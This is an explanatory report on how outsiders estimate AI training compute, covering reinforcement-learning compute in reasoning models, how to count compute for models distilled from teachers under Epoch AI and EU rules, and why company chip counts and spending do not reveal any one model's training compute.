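Epoch AI's estimate assumed about a hundred times too many rollouts. Even if every rollout had run to its length limit, the model would have generated a tenth of the 2 trillion tokens Epoch AI assumed. At an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, it would have generated only about 21 billion, and the formula gives 6e21 FLOP. The average was probably higher, because answers became much longer when DeepSeek raised the length limit for the last 2,200 updates. Doubling the average to 8,000 tokens gives 1.3e22 FLOP.

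The chip-hours support the same conclusion. An H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so 101,000 chip-hours at full speed would come to 3.6e23 FLOP, and no real run gets close to full speed. Epoch AI's estimate of 6e23 FLOP was therefore more than the chips could have done in that time. The total would be 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 FLOP at 5 to 20% utilisation, or 3.6e21 to 3.6e22 FLOP at 1 to 10%. Across both ranges, R1-Zero's RL would have used between 0.1 and 2% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's estimate was at least eight times too high, and probably around fifty times.

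Epoch AI had said its biggest uncertainty was the number of rollouts per update, but the alternative it mentioned would only have halved the result. It had also called utilisation as low as 5% unrealistic, whereas an average of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer would imply 2 to 4%. The two mistakes partly cancelled out in the dollar figure. Epoch AI put the RL cost at about $1 million, while DeepSeek's GPU hours, including those for R1 itself, come to $294,000 at the same price of $2 per hour. The error made little difference to the model's total compute because RL used so much less than pre-training.

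Applying R1-Zero's compute per update to another model could be just as misleading. Its 10,400 updates took 198 hours on 512 chips, or 69 seconds each. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL* (2026) reports that a single RL step on a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, took about 50 minutes, also on 512 chips. The two setups used different types of chip and probably defined a step differently, so a published number of steps is a poor guide to compute.

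### Which of R1's hours count?

DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours in total: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares this total with the 2.8 million hours of pre-training and puts post-training at about 5% of R1's compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* counts only R1-Zero and gets 3.75%. Both percentages are higher than the corresponding shares of FLOP because they compare chip-hours, and a chip usually performs fewer operations in an hour of RL than in an hour of pre-training.

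R1-Zero contributed training examples to R1, but not its weights. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to help create examples, fine-tuned V3-Base on them and ran a first stage of RL. It then collected answers from the resulting model, went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, mostly drawn from those answers, and ran a second RL stage of 1,700 updates. A strict count of the final training run would include the second fine-tuning and the second RL stage, which together took only part of the 41,000 hours and less than 1.5% as many hours as pre-training. A broader count could add the runs that produced the examples. The same choice arises when a developer trains on the outputs of another company's model.

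A similar question arises with Olmo 3, whose training the Allen Institute for AI documented in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, partly because the theory of RL is less developed than that of pre-training. For one fine-tuning stage, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. An estimator could reasonably count either 9,216 chip-hours for one run or 36,864 for all four.

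### Similar scores, different amounts

Epoch AI also examined two other reasoning models with published details. One was Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia says the RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours. Assuming 30% utilisation of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, Epoch AI estimated that this stage used 1.5e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the base model's pre-training compute. But Nvidia generated rollouts in an 8-bit format and updated the weights in a 16-bit one, so the 16-bit peak doesn't apply to the whole run.

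Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had a far smaller RL stage. It ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI read a length of about 10,000 tokens per rollout off a chart, which implies about 460 million generated tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Epoch AI estimated 4e19 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the tokens raises the estimate to 5e19 FLOP, still under 0.01% of pre-training compute.

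Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks, and Phi-4-reasoning also does well. Part of the apparent difference in compute came from the mistaken R1 figure. By Epoch AI's figures, R1-Zero used about four times as much RL compute as Llama-Nemotron Ultra, but R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 chip-hours and Nvidia's model took 140,000, on chips with the same peak speed. At 5 to 20% utilisation, Nvidia's chip-hours would amount to between 2.5e22 and 1e23 FLOP.

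Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage still used at least 70 times less compute than R1-Zero's. Before RL, Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had likewise used examples from R1. A model that has already learned to reason by imitation solves more of the problems at the start of RL, so fewer rollouts are spent on problems where every attempt fails. It also has less left to learn than R1-Zero, which had to discover long reasoning by trial and error. An outsider therefore can't infer from a good benchmark score how much RL a model went through. The phrase "reasoning training" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include the fine-tuning.

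### The evidence on closed models

The developers of closed reasoning models have published ratios and hints about their training compute. In its livestream announcing o3, OpenAI showed a chart of training compute against scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with roughly one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be implausible if the figure covered all of the model's training.

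The tenfold ratio between o3 and o1 can't be turned into an absolute amount unless the compute for one of them is known. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough guide to o1 because the two had similar scores. If R1-Zero used 6e23 FLOP, this would put o3 at about 6e24 FLOP. The range implied by DeepSeek's hours would put o3 between 4e22 and 7e23 FLOP. Both inferences are weak. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably the bigger model because it cost more to run, and similar scores can come from different amounts of RL. The correction also weakens Epoch AI's argument that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs. That argument relied on R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both having used more than 1e23 FLOP for RL, but R1 almost certainly used less.

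Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay that the amount being spent on RL was "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies, he wrote, were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or roughly 1e23 to 4e23 FLOP at 5 to 20% utilisation. Amodei did not say whether he had particular models in mind, and he could only guess at his competitors' spending, but DeepSeek's $294,000 falls between his two figures.

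xAI made the boldest claim. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pre-training compute. If the whole of Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP and the two parts were equal, RL took 2.5e26, more than three thousand times the highest plausible figure for R1-Zero. But companies often measure compute in chip-hours. If the chart did so, and utilisation during RL was a third of what it was in pre-training, RL would account for only a quarter of the operations, or about 1.3e26 FLOP. The chart is good evidence that xAI spent heavily on RL, but an outsider can't turn it into a precise figure.

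### Did RL compute grow tenfold every few months?

In 2025 Epoch AI described what would happen if RL compute kept growing as it had between o1 and o3. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported that pace as roughly tenfold every three to five months, which is 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year. The rate was based on only two models, which one company released four months apart. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year once RL took up a large share of total training compute, perhaps within a year.

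Grok 4 suggests that at least one company's RL compute matched its pre-training compute within months. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Total training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so xAI could not have kept up tenfold RL growth every few months for long. R1-Zero was a small run by DeepSeek and Grok 4 a huge one by xAI, so the increase between them over six months, though even faster than the claimed rate, doesn't measure how fast either company's RL grew.

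Open projects show no rapid growth in RL compute during 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, from October, describes a run of 100,000 chip-hours as massive, though R1-Zero had already used about as many on older chips. The RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 chips, or about 134,000 chip-hours. That is roughly a tenth of the 1.4 million that *Olmo 3* implies for the model's training. These projects had much smaller budgets than OpenAI or xAI, so they don't rule out rapid growth at those companies.

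Reports of heavier RL compute use in 2026 are harder to check. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up RL twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute for RL than had gone into pre-training the base model. This comparison also depends on the base model, since even a modest RL run looks large next to a small one. In the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute recent capability gains to growing RL compute.

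| Model | RL compared with pre-training | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data creation | About 5% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Roughly 10%, compared with all training | Chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Not clear |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, second-hand | Not clear |

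The table can't be read as a trend because it mixes companies, units and kinds of training. Better scores don't show how much RL compute has grown either. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that the data on RL scaling is thin and that developers have probably made RL much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, so later models may have improved with less additional compute than the early trend would suggest. To test the tenfold claim, researchers would need absolute figures for several successive models from the same frontier developer. The closest available source is OpenAI's chart, which covers only two models and gives no units.

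## How much compute should be counted for a model trained on another model's outputs?

Developers train some models, called students, on the output of other models, called teachers, which are usually larger or stronger. An outsider who knows a student's active parameters and training tokens can calculate the compute used in its own training in the usual way. But some of the student's ability comes from the teacher's computation, and people disagree about how much of that to include in the student's total.

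### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text. In distillation, it compares them with the teacher's probabilities for the same position. Suppose the text reads "the soup was too hot". The student learns only that "hot" came next from ordinary training. In distillation, the teacher might give "hot" 50%, "salty" 30% and "Tuesday" almost nothing, and the student can learn all of that from one word of text.

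Developers can also combine the two comparisons. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as:

loss = (1 − λ) × error against the real next token + λ × error against the teacher's probabilities

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the teacher. It was 1 in the main experiments, so the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

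To produce the probabilities, the teacher has to read the student's training text, which takes one forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. For a student with S active parameters, a teacher with T and a text of D tokens:

compute = 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D

The two terms are equal when the teacher is three times the size of the student. If the teacher is larger than that, it performs most of the operations.

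The alternative is synthetic data, which is text that the teacher generates and the developer adds to the student's training data. Generating a token takes about 2T operations, the same as reading one, but text that the developer discards also takes compute to generate. If the developer keeps a tenth of the text, each token it keeps takes about 20T operations. This method needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use another company's closed model as the teacher, as Microsoft did when it fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on examples from o3-mini.

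### Why a student can outperform its own compute

A student that learns from probabilities gets more information from each token, so it can reach a given level of performance with less training. Researchers don't agree on why this works. Busbridge and colleagues mention several explanations, including that the relative probabilities of the wrong tokens are informative and that the teacher's targets are less noisy than real text. Synthetic data can help because the developer can choose what the teacher writes about and discard the bad examples.

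Distillation can appear to save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal analysis, cites MiniMA, a small model that its developers distilled from Llama 2 7B with 50 times less compute. Both comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

 

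Busbridge and colleagues tested whether distillation still saves compute when the teacher's compute is counted. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts the student's error. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which rose with the student's size. The teacher also had to exist already or have other uses; otherwise, using all the compute to train the student directly gave a better result. Much of the compute that distillation appears to save has therefore already been used to train the teacher. These models were far smaller than frontier models, so the exact point at which ordinary training catches up may differ at the frontier.

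The same experiments suggest that outsiders can't infer a teacher's training compute from its student. The teacher's size and training tokens affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction error, so teachers with different amounts of compute but the same error had the same effect on the student. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, and some students outperformed their teachers.

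### Llama 4 Maverick and its unreleased teacher

Llama 4 Maverick is a well-documented example of a released model with an unreleased teacher. In Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company announced that it had "codistilled" Maverick from a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and Behemoth has 288 billion. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter post, puts Maverick's training data at about 22 trillion tokens, which gives:

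6 × 17e9 × 22e12 = 2.2e24 FLOP

Behemoth's compute is less certain. Meta described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens but didn't say how many of them Behemoth had processed. Thirty trillion tokens would give 5.2e25 FLOP, 23 times Maverick's figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Behemoth's compute at more than three times GPT-4's, or more than 6.3e25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta also disclosed that it used about 32,000 GPUs and that each achieved 390 trillion operations per second, but it didn't say how long the run lasted, which is needed to calculate compute from hardware. At that rate, the GPUs would take about 48 days to perform 5.2e25 FLOP.

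Running Behemoth on all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens just to produce probabilities would have taken 1.3e25 FLOP, almost six times as much as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this compute by using forward passes from Behemoth's own pre-training, and ran extra passes only for data it added for Maverick. The shared passes served both models, so an estimator could reasonably assign them to Behemoth, to Maverick or partly to each. Any compute Meta used on Behemoth after Maverick was finished can't have helped Maverick, so Behemoth's final total is the wrong number to add.

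Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on a researcher's own website, that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. Outsiders therefore can't download its weights or test it. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article on the release, lists the distillation details as undisclosed. Even so, Meta revealed more than it had to. If a developer never mentions a teacher, outsiders have no parameter count, token count or benchmark score to start from, and may not know the teacher exists.

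### Other confirmed cases, and a conjecture

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Counting it raises phi-4's training compute by a third if that budget includes data generation, or by a quarter if it doesn't. Either increase is small compared with the usual uncertainty in outside estimates, and Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The 25% figure is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size.

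*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that was trained with both methods and scores 94% on AIME 2026. Its main teacher, which the paper names as VibeThinker-3B, generated 5.5 million solutions containing about 26 billion tokens. The student then learned from the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position in those solutions.

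Prignano and colleagues estimate Limite's training compute at 1.71e21 FLOP. They include pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning but exclude reinforcement learning, and their formula counts only the student's operations. Generating 26 billion tokens with a three-billion-parameter teacher would take another 1.6e20 FLOP, or about 9%. The true figure is higher by an unknown amount, because the team discarded solutions that failed its checks and doesn't report how many tokens they contained. They also claim that Limite used one to three orders of magnitude less compute than models with similar scores. That comparison is loose because it counts different stages for different models, and only one stage for VibeThinker-3B.

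Distillation is also common in older model families. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the families that benefited from it during pre-training.

Whether OpenAI distilled GPT-5 from a larger model is only conjecture. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one if it had wanted to cut running costs, but offers no evidence that it did. If GPT-5 had been trained on GPT-4.5's outputs, the comparison would depend on the counting rule, because including all of GPT-4.5's compute in GPT-5's total would make GPT-5's total larger.

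### One student, four totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the compute count can vary with the counting rule. A student model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. Five trillion of those tokens come from a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters, which the developer had pre-trained on 40 trillion tokens. The developer uses all of the teacher's output, and uses the same teacher for four students in total.

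| What the student's total includes | Added compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 6 × 100e9 × 20e12 = 1.2e25 | 1.2e25 |
| Also the writing of the synthetic data | 2 × 500e9 × 5e12 = 5e24 | 1.7e25 |
| Also a quarter of the teacher's pre-training | 1.2e26 ÷ 4 = 3e25 | 4.7e25 |
| Also the other three quarters | 9e25 | 1.37e26 |

The largest total is more than 11 times the smallest, and even someone with full access to the developer's records would get four different totals.

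An outsider who can see only the final dataset can't tell how much of the teacher's text the developer discarded. If the developer had kept only a tenth, generating the text would have taken 5e25 FLOP instead of 5e24, and the second total would be 6.2e25.

### Which rule gives which total?

Epoch AI counts the compute used for a model's pre-training and post-training, but not for generating synthetic data. It says the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, took the same approach. This approach would give 1.2e25 FLOP for the hypothetical student model.

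Epoch AI's convention treats the compute used to generate training text differently depending on which model generates it. When Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning compute, it included the compute used to generate rollouts. If another model had written the same text beforehand, the convention would have excluded that compute.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, above which regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the compute counted towards this threshold should include the forward passes used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples. If a teacher generates 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible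 synthetic data and to train a teacher used in distillation. The invented student's total would be 1.7e25 FLOP if the data were private and 1.2e25 if they were public.

| | Epoch AI | Revoked US order | EU, for the 1e25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's pre-training and post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted | Counted unless the data are public |
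| Training the teacher | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted for distillation |
| Invented student's total (FLOP) | 1.2e25 | 1.2e25 | 1.7e25 or 1.2e25 |

Whether the synthetic data is private or public can decide whether a model passes the EU threshold. If the hypothetical student model had trained on 14 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, its own training would have used 8.4e24 FLOP. Private synthetic data would raise the total to 1.34e25 FLOP, above the threshold, while public data would leave it below.

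The guidelines' annex doesn't specifically mention the forward passes that produce a teacher's probabilities. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so passes run separately to train the student probably count. If Meta had run Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's data, Maverick's total would have been about 1.5e25 FLOP. Meta says it needed extra passes for only a minority of the data, which keeps the total below about 8.6e24 FLOP. On this reading, whether Maverick exceeds the threshold would depend on how Meta scheduled the work.

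The guidelines require developers to count the compute used to train an existing model if they build a new model from its weights, but not if they train a new model on its outputs. The new model may gain just as much from the outputs as it would from the weights.

Developers themselves may not know the figures. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, acknowledged that a company using another firm's model or dataset might not know how much compute was used to generate the text or how much text the other firm had rejected. The draft allowed reasonable estimates in such cases. The final guidelines let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

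### Should the teacher's training count?

The argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that it helps explain what the student can do. Researchers who leave it out will attribute too much of the student's performance to better algorithms. Leaving it out also creates a loophole, because a developer could train a teacher with 1.2e26 FLOP, keep it private and release only students that each count as 1.2e25. The findings of Busbridge and colleagues support this argument, since distillation loses its advantage when all the compute used to train a new teacher is counted toward a single student.

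Counting the teacher in full for every student, however, means that adding up the models' totals counts the teacher more than once. In the example, the developer used 1.2e26 FLOP on the teacher and, if all four students were alike, 1.7e25 on each of them, or 1.88e26 altogether. If a database listed the teacher and also included its full compute in every student's total, the entries would add up to 6.7e26, more than three times as much. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students avoids this, but each student's total would then fall whenever the developer trained another one. A fifth student would lower it from 4.7e25 to 4.1e25, even though the original students had not changed.

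A full count also assumes that all of the teacher's training was useful to the student. A student that learns only mathematics gains little from the compute its teacher spent on images or foreign languages. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* discusses adjusted compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the student's performance from scratch. This measure avoids dividing up the teacher's training and is more useful for predicting capabilities, but it is hypothetical, and estimating it requires comparable models trained without a teacher.

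Such models may be hard to find, because teacher models are often trained on other models' outputs themselves. Besides VibeThinker-3B, Limite learned from solutions by two Qwen3.8 models and from preference examples by two Qwen3 models. At least a third of its pre-training data was also synthetic. Tracing all the compute would require identifying the models that wrote the data and the models that helped train them. The Commission exempts public synthetic data partly because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

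For most purposes, separate figures would be more useful than a single total. A developer could report the compute used to train the student model, the compute used for other models' forward passes, and the names of those models. Readers could then count whichever compute was relevant to their question, and a database could avoid counting the same operation twice.

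## Why does knowing a company's chips not reveal what one model used?

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a leading AI company uses to within a factor of two, even if it publishes nothing about its models. They can draw on chip makers' sales reports to shareholders, satellite photos of data centers, and cloud bills obtained by journalists. But a company divides its chips among serving users, running experiments, training models it later abandons, and training several models it releases, often all in the same month. Its total number of chips therefore doesn't show how many it used to train one model, or for how long.

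### Which company uses the chips?

The broadest figure is the number of AI chips in the world. Using financial reports and analysts' estimates, Epoch AI calculated that the total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This unit weights each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100's, so analysts can add up different kinds of chip.

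The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but not all of them are available for its own models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. Outside analysts thought Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025.

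The company that built a data center may also not be the one using it. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Anyone who still assumed that Colossus 1 trains Grok models would attribute those chips to the wrong company.

The evidence for OpenAI is better because the company has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia's various chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia had sold them a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by the power each kind of chip draws in a server (1,275 watts for an H100) plus an allowance for networking and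 other equipment.

The estimate from power for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and market rental prices is 1.64 million. The two estimates agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives similar estimates for four other developers. The range for Google DeepMind is the widest, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips internally. Part of the uncertainty about OpenAI is whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI doesn't control those chips, but counting them could raise its total by up to about 25%.

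### The most that one run could have used

A chip count sets a ceiling on the size of a training run, as long as there is also a limit on how long the run can last. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a company that starts a very long run would do better to wait, start later with better tools and finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months stop making economic sense, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If OpenAI had put all of its chips at the end of 2025 into one run of that length, at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the run would have come to:

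1.74e6 chips × 989e12 × 0.4 × 2.26e7 seconds ≈ 1.6e28 FLOP

That ceiling is about 30 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. It would rule out a rumoured 1e29 FLOP model, but not any estimate that people are seriously considering.

A single site gives a lower ceiling on one model's training compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data center at the time, could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, 70 runs amount to about 1.5e27 FLOP. Microsoft could have used those three months for one run of that total size, for 70 smaller ones or for serving users, and a satellite image would look much the same in each case.

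The practical limit is lower still, because a company has other uses for its chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that tying up around half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for users and experiments. This limit is weaker than the physical ceiling because it assumes the company acts sensibly. A company that cared enough about one large model could serve fewer users for a while.

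### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

The best-studied example of how a frontier developer divides its compute is OpenAI's spending in 2024, which Epoch AI analyzed. The totals come from The Information and The New York Times, whose reporters had seen documents that OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024. They reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortized (spread in the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI took the $1 billion to be one year's share, assumed a period of two years, and counted $2 billion. It then combined training and research into a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

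Epoch AI next estimated the cost of each model's final training run. It included models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the estimated number of chips by the training time and the rental price. For the others, it started from ranges of compute, such as 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo, and converted them into dollars. These estimates totaled about $500 million.

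| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | About 26% |
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | About 7% |
| Everything else in R&D | About $4.5 billion | About 66% |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, runs to test a design before committing to it, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI cannot divide the $4.5 billion among these.

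Several of the inputs are uncertain. The investor documents were not audited, and their figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. If OpenAI amortized its research compute over four years instead of two, R&D would come to $7 billion and final runs would be 7% of it instead of 10%. GPT-4.5 also accounts for most of the $500 million estimated for final runs. Its cost is about $390 million at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, but would be $1.2 billion at the top of every range. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the R&D total, so the finding that most R&D compute went to something other than final runs is much more certain than the 10% figure.

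An outsider can't use the $500 million to work out a particular model's compute. Epoch AI got that figure by adding up outside estimates for individual models, so it adds no information about any of them.

### Does the split hold for other companies?

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both disclosed their R&D compute spending in share prospectuses. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

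These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips sit idle more during experiments, as researchers fix errors, restart failed jobs or prepare the next test. If experiments ran at 20% utilisation and final runs at 35%, a final run that used 10% of the money would account for about 16% of the FLOP.

The spending figures for Anthropic separate serving users from other work but don't isolate the final training runs. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion was fairly close to the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later reported from the company's prospectus. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports $8.95 billion in total, of which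 $2.38 billion went to serving customers.

The split between serving and R&D can also change quickly. At Anthropic, serving took about 40% of compute spending in 2025 but 27% in the first half of 2026, or at most 34% if free access is included. At OpenAI, serving's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. An outsider who applied last year's split, or another company's, could be off by a factor of two before dividing the R&D share among models.

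### GPT-4.5, estimated from its cluster

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing the model's training compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the model. It estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate. It also estimated that training lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

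Epoch AI wanted a cost, so it multiplied chip-hours by a price and needed no utilisation figure. To get FLOP instead, an outsider has to assume one, and 30 to 40% is reasonable for a run of this size. At the H100's 16-bit peak, the two ends are:

40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 989e12 × 0.3 = 9.2e25 FLOP

100,000 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 989e12 × 0.4 = 5.6e26 FLOP

The high figure is about six times the low one. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 2.5 in that spread, the duration 1.8 and the utilisation 1.3. However, the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently, and the utilisation range also runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the 10th and 90th percentiles for training compute are about 1.3e26 and 4.0e26 FLOP.

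The number format makes the estimate more uncertain. Chua notes in *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* that OpenAI's launch video described the model as trained aggressively at low precision. If that meant 8-bit numbers throughout, the upper end of the estimate would double to 1.1e27 FLOP. Doubling is probably too much, because developers who train in 8-bit usually keep some calculations in 16-bit, and chips tend to achieve a smaller share of their higher 8-bit peak speed. Chua's post is also a second-hand summary of one remark, and it doesn't name the format.

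Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has a figure of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, based on benchmark scores, which is below the entire range estimated from hardware. The scores may be misleading, because they indicate compute correctly only if OpenAI turned compute into performance about as efficiently as other developers did. A model that performs poorly for its size will look as if it used less compute than it did. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

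The hardware estimate could also be wrong, because it assumes that OpenAI used all the chips in the estimated cluster for GPT-4.5 for the whole period. If some of them ran other experiments, the estimate is too high. It could also be too low. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and that the company had to train it on several. Images of Goodyear would cover all of them if he meant several buildings on one campus, but not if he meant different locations.

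### GPT-5: less training, more research

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Until around September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Developers then introduced reasoning techniques that Epoch AI estimates let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

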